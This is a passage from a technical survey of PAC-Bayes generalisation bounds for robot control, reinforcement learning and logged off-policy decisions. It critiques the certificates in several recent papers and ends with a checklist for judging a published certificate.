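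The baseline had no regularisation. The prior was a Gaussian centred at zero, which penalises large weights, and Boroujeni and colleagues tuned its width by a search. The comparison therefore shows that regularisation helps when there are 32 examples, but not that the bound sets its strength better than ordinary tuning would.

They had to loosen the optimised bound to compute it, because it contains the Gibbs posterior's normalising constant $Z$. They estimate $Z$ by drawing controllers from the prior, with a correction for sampling error that involves $e^{\lambda}$. With 32 sequences and $\delta = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is 24.3 and $e^\lambda$ is about 35 billion, so a million draws give a correction of about 460, although the cost is at most 1. With this prior, the computed bounds were above 1 for up to 128 sequences.

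Learning the prior from part of the data brought every bound below 1, even with four sequences. One reason is that $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to the data left for the second stage. If 8 of the 32 sequences remain, $\lambda$ is 6.1 and the correction for a million draws is 0.08. However, the bound's constant terms then add up to 0.47, so the certificate would be at least 0.47 for controllers with a cost of about 0.07.

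### A bound borrowed as a regulariser

A diffusion policy is a neural network that starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a sequence of robot actions remains. It learns from human demonstrations, and its training loss is the error in predicting the noise. In *PAC-DP*, Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues (2026) train such a policy on McAllester's 2003 form of the bound, but they multiply the divergence by a factor between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$. At $10^{-5}$, a divergence of 100,000 nats is counted as one nat. The bound also requires a loss with an upper limit, and this loss has none. Their training objective is therefore not a bound, and they report no certificate.

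It often helps as a regulariser, especially with few demonstrations. With 20 demonstrations of picking up a can, success rose from 78% to 91%. With 200 demonstrations of the hardest task, hanging a tool on a stand, success rose from 64% to 86%. These figures are for the best of eight settings on each task. Averaged over all eight, success on the tool task was still 83%, but success on a task in which two arms hand over an object was 67%, below the ordinary policy's 80%. Yeganegi and colleagues also found that a smaller prediction error did not always mean more successes, so even a valid bound on this loss would not guarantee that the robot completes its task.

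### Counting steps with a Markov chain

Treating each episode as one example wastes information if its late steps depend little on its early ones. Concentration inequalities for Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one, can recover some of that information.

Mahdi Fard and Joelle Pineau brought PAC-Bayes bounds to reinforcement learning in 2010, and extended them with Csaba Szepesvári in 2011. The 2011 bound relies on the Bellman error, the mismatch between a state's predicted return and the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. These errors accumulate, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ an error of 0.01 at every step can add up to an error of 1 in the predicted return. According to *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, a 2026 conference paper by Abdelkrim Zitouni and co-authors, the number of samples this approach needs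 grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$, a factor of 100 million at $\gamma = 0.99$. The resulting bounds are vacuous for long problems.

PBAC, an algorithm that Zitouni and co-authors use as a baseline, treats the sequence of Bellman errors as a Markov chain. They show with a counterexample that the sequence need not be one. Two states both have an error of 0, but one always leads to an error of +1 and the other to −1, so the current error does not determine the distribution of the next.

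Their own bound avoids Bellman errors and works with the discounted return directly. The proof starts by asking how much one step can matter. Take $n$ independent episodes (the paper writes $T$) with costs between $-R_{\max}$ and 0. Changing the $h$th step of one episode, and nothing else, moves the average discounted cost by at most $\gamma^{h-1}R_{\max}/n$. Squaring these limits and adding them over all steps and episodes gives

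$$\|c\|^2 = \frac{R_{\max}^2\,(1-\gamma^{2H})}{n\,(1-\gamma^2)}.$$

If the steps were independent, McDiarmid's inequality would limit the exponential moment in terms of $\|c\|^2$, much as Hoeffding's inequality did for single visits. Daniel Paulin's extension to Markov chains multiplies $\|c\|^2$ by a mixing time, $t_{\text{mix}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[e^{\lambda(R(d)-\hat R_n(d))}\right] \le e^{\lambda^2\|c\|^2 t_{\text{mix}}/8}.$$

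The change of measure and Markov's inequality then work as before. The proof applies them to the squared gap between true and empirical risk, which removes $\lambda$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$ at once,

$$R(\pi_Q) \le \hat R_n(\pi_Q) + \sqrt{\frac{R_{\max}^2(1-\gamma^{2H})}{n(1-\gamma^2)}\;t_{\text{mix}}\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\right)}.$$

The mixing time measures how quickly the chain's distribution stops depending on its starting state. Let $m(\varepsilon)$ be the number of steps after which any two starting states lead to distributions that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation. Then $t_{\text{mix}}$ is the smallest value of $m(\varepsilon)\left(\frac{2-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^2$ over all $\varepsilon$ below 1. The squared factor is at least 4, and at $\varepsilon = 1/4$ it is 5.4. If the effect of a stumble on a robot's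 state distribution, like that of any other difference in starting state, falls to at most 1/4 in total variation within 10 steps, then $t_{\text{mix}}$ is at most about 54.

The next table gives the penalty for 100 episodes of 500 steps, with $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$. The last row instead uses the square-root bound from the start, with each episode counted as one example.

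| Mixing time | Penalty at 10 nats | Penalty at 100 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 | 14.4 |
| 100 | 25.2 | 71.8 |
| 1,000 | 79.7 | 227 (vacuous) |
| None needed (whole episodes) | 27.5 | 72.1 |

The best possible policy has a risk of −99.3, so a penalty of 25 is large but tolerable. The Markov-chain bound is tighter than the simpler bound only if $t_{\text{mix}}$ is below about 119 at 10 nats or 101 at 100 nats. Because $t_{\text{mix}}$ includes a squared factor of at least 4, the chain would have to mix within 25 to 30 steps. The Markov-chain bound is more useful when the data consist of a few very long runs.

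The theorem also has a weak point when the new policy differs from the one that collected the episodes. Zitouni and co-authors assume that the weighted rewards stay between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and that $\|c\|^2$ stays the same. But the weight multiplies the whole episode, so changing the action at step 400 changes the weight on every reward, including the one at step 1. The proof limits the effect of that change to $0.99^{399} = 0.018$, divided by $n$, but the effect could be as large as 99 divided by $n$. The constant is therefore valid for evaluating the policy that collected the data, but too small for other policies.

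### Can anyone know the mixing time?

No one can compute $t_{\text{mix}}$ for a real robot or a neural-network policy in a continuous world, because it is a worst case over all starting states. Zitouni and co-authors estimate it from the rewards, by measuring how many steps the correlation between earlier and later rewards takes to decay. They check the result against other signals, start from a cautious value and keep the largest estimate seen so far.

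Overestimating the mixing time only loosens the bound, but underestimating it makes the bound invalid, and the method does not bound the probability of an underestimate. Reward correlations can also miss rare events. If a simulated cheetah sometimes lands on its back and stays there for hundreds of steps, but never does so in the 100 recorded episodes, its rewards would suggest a short mixing time. Another 2025 approach, by Vahe Karagulyan and Pierre Alquier, replaces the mixing time with a quantity called the pseudo-spectral gap, but estimating that gap from data currently requires a finite set of states or a specific parametric model.

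The episodes here are independent, so the whole-episode bound does not require a mixing time. It would be the safer certificate to report unless there is strong outside evidence that the chain mixes quickly.

### Minimising the bound during training

PB-SAC, the algorithm in the same paper, builds on soft actor-critic (SAC). In SAC, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts the discounted return. PB-SAC adds a Gaussian posterior centred on the actor's weights. Most of the training is ordinary SAC, but every 20,000 steps the algorithm does the following:

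1. It runs the current policy for 100 fresh episodes of 500 steps and estimates the mixing time.
2. It splits these episodes in two. On one part it minimises the bound, alternating between the posterior and $\lambda$ with the square-root relaxation described earlier.
3. It computes the certificate on the other part.
4. It freezes the actor and retrains the critic on 256 policies drawn from the posterior. Without this step, performance dropped after each update and then slowly recovered.

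Between updates the algorithm also explores by drawing several policies from the posterior and following the one with the highest critic value. It occasionally moves the prior towards the posterior, which keeps the divergence from growing too large.

Zitouni and co-authors tested PB-SAC on four simulated walking and running tasks (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d), for a million steps each. They present certificates and returns only as curves. The certified return rose during training on all four tasks, and on HalfCheetah it became informative within 100,000 steps. The HalfCheetah certificates stayed meaningful even with the mixing time fixed at 1,000. Returns were competitive with plain SAC. On a version of Ant with delayed rewards, PB-SAC finished ahead of both SAC and PBAC, a method designed for such tasks.

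The experiments leave some doubt about whether the certificates hold. The implementation normalises the importance weights to sum to 1, and the paper asserts that this keeps the certificate conservative, as clipping does. But normalising can raise weights. If two episodes have equal returns and weights of 0.2 and 0.6, the plain estimate is 40% of that return and the normalised one is 100%. Each certificate can also fail with probability up to 10%, and a full run produces 50 of them. A union bound that makes all 50 hold together with probability at least 90% would add 3.9 nats.

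The certificate is looser than the data split requires. The posterior is fixed before the algorithm uses the second part of the episodes, so an ordinary test-set bound applies, with no divergence term. Including the divergence makes the penalty 2.2 times as wide as necessary when the divergence is 10 nats, and 6.2 times when it is 100 nats. The certificates also need a lot of data. The fresh episodes before each update contain 50,000 steps, 2.5 times the number of training steps between updates.

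### Certificates for a frozen policy

Tasdighi and colleagues certify a fixed policy. They train it with REDQ, another actor-critic method, then freeze it and run it for 100 episodes. Each example pairs a state the policy visits with the discounted return from that point on. Neighbouring examples are nearly identical, so the researchers keep only some of them. They train Bayesian neural networks to predict a state's return and bound the squared prediction error with recursive PAC-Bayes, using up to six chunks of data.

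The experiments used five simulated robots, with policies trained for 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 steps. Six chunks generally gave the tightest bounds, and on the Humanoid robot the six-chunk bounds matched the non-recursive ones with half as much data. The certificates also correlated with the actual test errors, at above 0.9 on almost all the robots for the better-trained policies. For the least-trained Hopper policies the correlation was only 0.65, up from 0.4 with a simple data-free prior.

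These certificates bound the return predictor's error and don't directly measure how good the policy is. A robot that always falls over immediately has a very predictable return, so its policy could get an excellent certificate. The bound also assumes independent examples, and thinning only reduces the dependence between them. Keeping one example per episode would satisfy the assumption but leave only 100 examples.

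### Logs from successive deployments

The streaming service's data are dependent in a different way, even if it shows each visitor only one film. Every week it trains on its whole log, deploys the new policy and logs more visits. The visitors are still fresh draws, but the policy that chose their films depends on earlier visits.

Importance weighting still works when the logging policy depends on earlier data. The policy in use at each visit is known given everything that happened before it, so each weighted cost is still correct on average. The accumulated estimation error is therefore a martingale, a sequence whose next value is on average equal to its current one. Flynn and colleagues describe Hoeffding-type, Bernstein-type and kl bounds that use this property and hold for changing logging policies, as long as a single limit on the importance weights applies to all of them. For clipped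 weights, the survey gives the Hoeffding and Bernstein types in this general form, but the kl bound only for a single fixed logging policy.

*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* extends the logarithmic smoothing bound in this way. If $z_i$ is again the scaled weighted cost of visit $i$, then $1+z_i$ still averages $1+\lambda|R(d)|$ given the past, whichever policy logged the visit. For each rule $d$, the product

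$$M_n(d) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1+z_i}{1+\lambda|R(d)|}$$

is thus a martingale with an average of 1, and so is its average over rules drawn from the prior. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative martingale starting at 1 *ever* exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Using it in place of Markov's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$ and after every deployment at once,

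$$R(\pi_Q) \le \hat R_n^{\lambda}(\pi_Q) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}.$$

The service can minimise this bound at each deployment without the failure probabilities adding up. This is a small benefit, since a union bound over ten deployments would add only 2.3 nats. The larger benefit is that the bound uses all the data, even though different policies collected them. But the guarantee requires the same $\lambda$ throughout, and the prior stays at the first policy, so the divergence tends to grow as the service improves on that policy.

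A second algorithm in the same paper instead bounds the new policy's risk minus the average risk of the policies deployed so far. For each visit, it compares the weighted cost with the observed cost. If the deployed policy was certain of its action and the new rule agrees, the two are equal and the visit adds no noise. The noise therefore shrinks as the deployed policies approach the best one. After $k$ deployments of $m$ visits each, the gap to the best policy falls like $1/(\sqrt m\,k^{\alpha})$ for any chosen $\alpha$ below 1, compared with $1/\sqrt{mk}$ for the first algorithm. This assumes that the best action is clearly better than the others in enough contexts and that every policy in the class gives it some minimum probability. The constant worsens as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

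In the experiments, guessing an image's label correctly counted as a success 80% of the time and guessing wrongly 20% of the time, so the best possible risk was −0.80. Every row used the same total number of visits, and the first policy guessed at random.

| Deployments | MNIST, first algorithm | MNIST, second | CIFAR-100, first | CIFAR-100, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.674 | −0.678 | −0.197 | −0.207 |
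| 5 | −0.758 | −0.766 | −0.344 | −0.380 |
| 10 | −0.782 | −0.791 | −0.406 | −0.455 |
| 100 | −0.781 | −0.789 | −0.508 | −0.558 |

Redeploying helped far more than the choice of algorithm, particularly on CIFAR-100, where a random policy rarely tries the right one of the 100 labels. The table gives the true risks of the learned policies and does not show how tight the bounds were.

### Online regret

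An online algorithm updates its policy after every round. The usual measure of its performance is cumulative regret, the total reward it has lost compared with always following the best policy. A bound that holds for all rounds at once can be summed over the rounds to bound the regret.

The results here are much weaker than those for logged data. Flynn and colleagues found that the few existing PAC-Bayes regret bounds were all loose, and that the algorithms built on them did noticeably worse than the best alternatives. They attribute this to loose limits on the variance of importance-weighted estimates, which both the bounds and the algorithms use.

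Suppose there are ten actions, and an algorithm has learned to choose the best one 91% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. If the best action succeeds 80% of the time, the variance of its weighted reward is $0.8/0.91 - 0.8^2 = 0.24$. The general upper bound on this variance is one over the smallest probability of any action, which is 100. A Bernstein-type penalty grows with the square root of the variance, so using the general bound makes the penalty about 20 times too large for the action the algorithm chooses most. Raising the smallest probability would lower the bound, but the algorithm would then choose bad actions more often, which adds regret.

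## What a certificate leaves out at deployment

Suppose the streaming service receives a certificate that a new policy's risk is at most −0.346, with probability 95%, compared with −0.30 for the current policy. The arithmetic is correct, but whether the new policy will do better next month also depends on how the service uses the posterior, whether the log records the right probabilities, who visits next month, and how many other certificates the service has issued.

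### One rule instead of the average

The usual bound limits the average risk of rules drawn from $Q$, so it applies to a policy that draws a new rule for every visitor. Many teams instead want one fixed rule, so that a patient who asks twice gets the same diagnosis and an engineer can reproduce a decision.

A randomised policy can have a good average risk and still draw a worse rule. The 80/20 mixture of rule A (risk −0.40) and rule B (risk −0.30) has an average risk of −0.38, but a service that draws one rule and keeps it has a one-in-five chance of getting B, which is no better than its current policy.

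Catoni's single-draw bound, in which the log-ratio of $Q$ to $P$ at the drawn rule replaces the KL divergence, covers this case. In its kl form, for a rule $d$ drawn once from $Q$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample and the draw together,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_n(d),\,R(d)\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\left[\ln\frac{Q(d)}{P(d)} + \ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}\right].$$

According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, almost every PAC-Bayes bound has a single-draw version of this kind.

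For two Gaussians of equal width, the log-ratio has a mean equal to the divergence and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. When the divergence is 50 nats, the standard deviation is 10 nats. With 10,000 visits, the square-root penalty is 0.054 for a draw at the mean, 0.063 for a draw two standard deviations above it and 0.044 for a draw two standard deviations below it. The service can compute the drawn rule's empirical risk exactly, so it needs no Monte Carlo correction.

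The service has to fix $Q$ before it draws a rule, and then draw once. If it redraws until the ratio looks good, the guarantee fails for the same reason it fails after any other search. The service can draw ten rules and keep the best if it adds $\ln 10 = 2.3$ nats.

The log-ratio is also hard to train on because it jumps with every draw. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, replace it with the Rényi divergence, which depends on the whole prior and posterior distributions. In one of their settings, on the hardest of three datasets, training on log-ratio bounds ended about 900 nats from the prior with certificates of 0.41 or more. Training on the Rényi bound stayed within 4 nats and certified 0.31, with almost the same test error. They estimate that their bound is looser by about 0.002 for 5,000 examples,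 but that figure covers only the constants, not the larger divergence. For Gaussians of equal width, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is twice the KL divergence, so a posterior with a KL divergence of 50 nats from the prior has a Rényi divergence of 100.

### Letting the rules vote

A service can also remove the randomness by letting all the rules vote, with $Q$ as their weights. If each case has one right answer, whenever the vote is wrong, at least half the weight is on rules that are wrong, so the vote's loss is at most twice the rules' average loss under $Q$.

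Bounding the weighted vote's loss by twice the average loss is useless for the streaming service. Its certificate of −0.346 corresponds to a loss of 0.654, which doubles to 1.31, above the maximum possible loss of 1. The doubling argument also fails if a visitor would be happy with several films. Suppose rules with 40% of the weight pick a film the visitor would abandon, and the rest split evenly between two films the visitor would finish. The average loss is 0.4, but the bad film wins the vote, so the vote's loss is 1, more than double the average.

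Deploying the posterior's mean parameters raises the same problem. For linear Gaussian policies, the film with the highest mean score is also the one the randomised policy shows most often, so the mean parameters give the same choice as the vote. For neural networks, people usually try to show that small changes to the weights barely change the output. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) proves that, for one standard method of this kind, the resulting bound can't be tighter than one that holds simultaneously for every rule the algorithm is likely to learn.

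The factor of two is a worst case. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, start from an identity that holds for any fixed rule $d$. Let $u$ be the average loss of rules drawn from $Q$ on the cases that $d$ gets right, and $v$ their average loss on the cases that $d$ gets wrong. Then

$$R(d) = \frac{R(\pi_Q) - u}{v - u}.$$

If $d$ is the vote, $v$ is at least 0.5 and $u$ is at least 0, which gives the factor of two. Some weights give a smaller factor. With three rules weighted 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the smallest group that can outvote the rest has weight 0.60, so the factor falls to 1.67. Leblanc and Germain report certificates for single classifiers up to twice as tight as the usual ones, though the classifiers are sometimes less accurate.

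*On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) combines single draws with votes by putting the posterior over sets of voting weights, so that one draw gives a complete, fixed vote. The table shows its average certificates on the error rate, at 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Examples | Factor-two bound | Average over random votes | One drawn vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
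| Haberman | 306 | 75.7% | 42.2% | 51.5% |
| Australian | 690 | 43.3% | 28.6% | 33.0% |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 12.3% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| MNIST | 70,000 | 47.2% | 15.9% | 16.0% |

The penalty for fixing the vote is almost nothing on a large dataset and nine percentage points on a few hundred examples. The MNIST figure comes from a method that trains voters on each half of the data, certifies them on the other half, and bounds the average error of two drawn votes. A team that keeps only one of those votes needs that vote's own bound, computed on half the data.

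Another drawback of a fixed rule is that it takes the same action every time in a given context, so anyone learning from the next log will get no information about the alternatives.

### Wrong logging probabilities

Bounds for logged decisions assume that the recorded action probabilities are exact. In the earlier two-film example, the log recorded a probability of 0.2 for the thriller and 0.8 for the comedy, and the new policy, which swaps these probabilities, had a true risk of −0.45. If the recommender times out on one visit in sixteen and the page falls back to the thriller, the thriller's real share is 0.25, but the log still records 0.2.

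In 10,000 visits, 2,500 visitors see the thriller and 1,250 of them finish it, each with a weight of 4. The other 7,500 see the comedy and 1,875 of them finish it, each with a weight of a quarter. The estimate is −0.547, which is too low by 0.097. A longer log shrinks the penalty but doesn't reduce this error. In general, an action's contribution is multiplied by its true probability divided by its recorded one. Training on the bound makes the error worse because it favours films whose recorded probabilities are too low.

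A quick check is to average the importance weights, which should give 1 but here gives 1.19. With correct probabilities and 10,000 visits, the standard error would be 0.015, so the difference is far too large to be chance. Errors that cancel across contexts can pass this check, so the service should repeat it for separate groups of visitors.

The service can keep its guarantee if it can reliably bound the error in its recorded probabilities. Suppose that no film's true probability is more than 1.25 times its recorded one. Multiplying every recorded probability by 1.25 makes all the weights smaller and raises the estimate to −0.44, just above the true risk. Because costs are at most 0, smaller weights can never lower the estimate, so this correction errs on the safe side, as clipping does.

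When nobody recorded the probabilities, someone has to estimate them, and the certificate must also bound the estimation error. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that this extra error is additive and vanishes as the probability estimates improve. Doubly robust estimators reduce it further by predicting each cost with a model and using importance weights only to correct the model's mistakes. *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* (2020) shows that, for large samples, this limits the bias to the probability error times the model error. If the model in the two-film example misjudges the thriller's completion rate by 0.05 and is right about the comedy, the bias is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.01 instead of 0.097.

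Tests with noisy probabilities can be easier than they look. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* divides the true probabilities by random noise with an average of 1. This multiplies the weights by the same noise, so the plain estimate becomes noisier but stays right on average. Errors from a timeout that always favours the same film may not average out in this way.

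If a doctor chose treatments partly based on information missing from the record, the treatment probabilities estimated from that record will be wrong. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* handles this by taking the worst case over a set of possible weights, but the analyst must choose the size of that set.

### Actions the logging policy never took

A new policy may choose actions that the log doesn't contain. Suppose the service adds a film after the log ends, and the new policy shows it to 30% of visitors, 60% of whom would finish it. On the other 70% of visits, the policy's average cost is −0.45. The log contains no visits with the new film, so the film adds nothing to the estimate. The estimate is −0.315, while the true risk is −0.495.

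With costs between −1 and 0, zero is the worst possible cost, so the bound remains valid and the new film gets no credit. With losses between 0 and 1, zero is the best possible value. The estimated loss is then 0.385, while the true loss is 0.505, and training on that estimate would move the policy towards films that nobody has seen. Anyone reading a certificate based on importance weights should therefore check the sign of the costs. A control variate with $\xi = -1/2$ treats an unseen film as a half success. Only the bias term $B$ corrects this, and only if it sums over all the films, including the new one.

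Many papers avoid this problem by assumption. *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (2023) requires the probability of treatment to stay a fixed distance from both 0 and 1, and describes this as standard. A hospital that never gives a drug to patients over 80 violates the assumption. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) develops a method for evaluating policies from logs that violate it. A service that controls its own logging policy can most simply fix the problem by showing every film occasionally.

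### A different population

The guarantee applies to new visitors from the population that produced the log. If the log covers December and the policy goes live in March, the policy can perform worse than the bound even if the bound is correct for the December population.

A bound can allow for a stated amount of change in the population. Suppose the two populations differ by at most $\nu$ in total variation. The share of visitors in any group then changes by at most $\nu$, even if the group is defined partly by reactions to the films. For costs between −1 and 0, the risk rises by at most $\nu$, so $\nu = 0.05$ weakens the certificate from −0.346 to −0.296. The guaranteed improvement over the current policy can fall by $2\nu$, because the change might hurt the new policy and help the old one. A guaranteed improvement of 0.046 therefore stays above zero only if $\nu$ is below 0.023.

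For small losses, it is better to limit the ratio by which any kind of visitor can become more common. If no kind becomes more than 1.2 times as common as before, the average loss grows by at most a factor of 1.2, so a classifier with a certified error of 5% is certified at 6%. For the streaming policy, the same factor raises a loss of 0.654 to 0.785 and changes the certificate to −0.215.

If the service knows how the mix of visitors will change, it can correct for the change. Suppose new subscribers made up 20% of the log and will make up 40% of next month's visitors. The service can weight their visits by 2 and everyone else's by 0.75. The largest possible weighted loss is then twice as large, which doubles the penalty in a bound that uses only the range of the losses. The correction assumes that new subscribers will behave as earlier ones did.

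The log has no data on how much the population will change after it ends, so the service has to choose $\nu$ by judgement. Past changes offer some guidance, since the service can compute a certificate from the earlier months of the log and compare it with the policy's estimated risk in the last month.

### Twenty certificates at 95%

Suppose the service trains a new policy every week and certifies each one with $\delta = 0.05$. After 20 weeks, the union bound guarantees only that all the certificates hold with probability at least $1 - 20\times0.05 = 0$. If the failures were independent, all 20 would hold with probability at least 36%. The expected number of false certificates is at most one, but there is no way to tell which certificates are false.

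The repair loosens the bound only slightly because $\delta$ sits inside a logarithm. A service that expects to issue 20 certificates can use $\delta = 0.0025$ for each, which adds 3.0 nats. If the number isn't known in advance, it can use $\delta = 0.05/(k(k+1))$ for certificate $k$, since these values never total more than 0.05. The table is for 10,000 visits and a divergence of 50 nats per certificate.

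| Failure probability per certificate | All 20 hold with probability | Penalty in week 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | at least 0 | 0.0540 |
| 0.0025 | at least 95% | 0.0554 |
| $0.05/(k(k+1))$ in week $k$ | at least 95% | 0.0567 |

After ten years of weekly releases, the third method's penalty would still be only 0.0595.

Every probabilistic statement behind a decision needs a share of the allowed failure probability. For a weekly release, these statements include the bound on the new policy's risk, the limit on the current policy's risk and any Monte Carlo correction. Boroujeni and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound on a controller's cost, each with probability $1-\delta$, and state that both hold together with probability $1-2\delta$. If the streaming service splits its weekly 0.0025 evenly between the new policy's bound and the current policy's risk, the guaranteed improvement of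 its first candidate is 0.026, down from 0.032 when the whole 5% was used for that candidate alone.

The failure probability $\delta$ has to cover every certificate the service computes, including those it never publishes. Suppose all of a hundred candidates are slightly worse than the current policy. The service will deploy only those whose bounds wrongly indicate an improvement, so every certificate it acts on will be false. $\delta$ limits how often certificates fail among all those computed, but not the share of false certificates among deployed policies.

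### Questions to ask about a published certificate

1. Did the team fix the prior without using the data that the bound counts? Common slips are a logging policy retrained on the same log, and features from a network that has already seen it.
2. How did the team choose $\lambda$ or $\beta$? It should be fixed in advance, come from a grid with a union bound, or belong to a bound that holds for all values at once.
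3. Is the published number the value of the bound, or of a tuned objective that resembles one? A weight on the divergence that the theorem doesn't contain is the usual sign.
4. Does the certificate cover the rule in use? A fresh draw for each case, one draw kept for good, a majority vote and the mean parameters need different bounds.
5. If the team estimated the empirical risk by sampling rules, did it correct for the sampling error?
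6. Where did the logging probabilities come from, and do the importance weights average 1?
7. Are the costs at most 0, so that clipped weights and missing actions err on the safe side?
8. When did the team collect the data, and how much change in the population would use up the margin?
9. How many policies, settings and earlier certificates share the failure probability?
10. What is the current policy's risk, and how far below it is the certificate?
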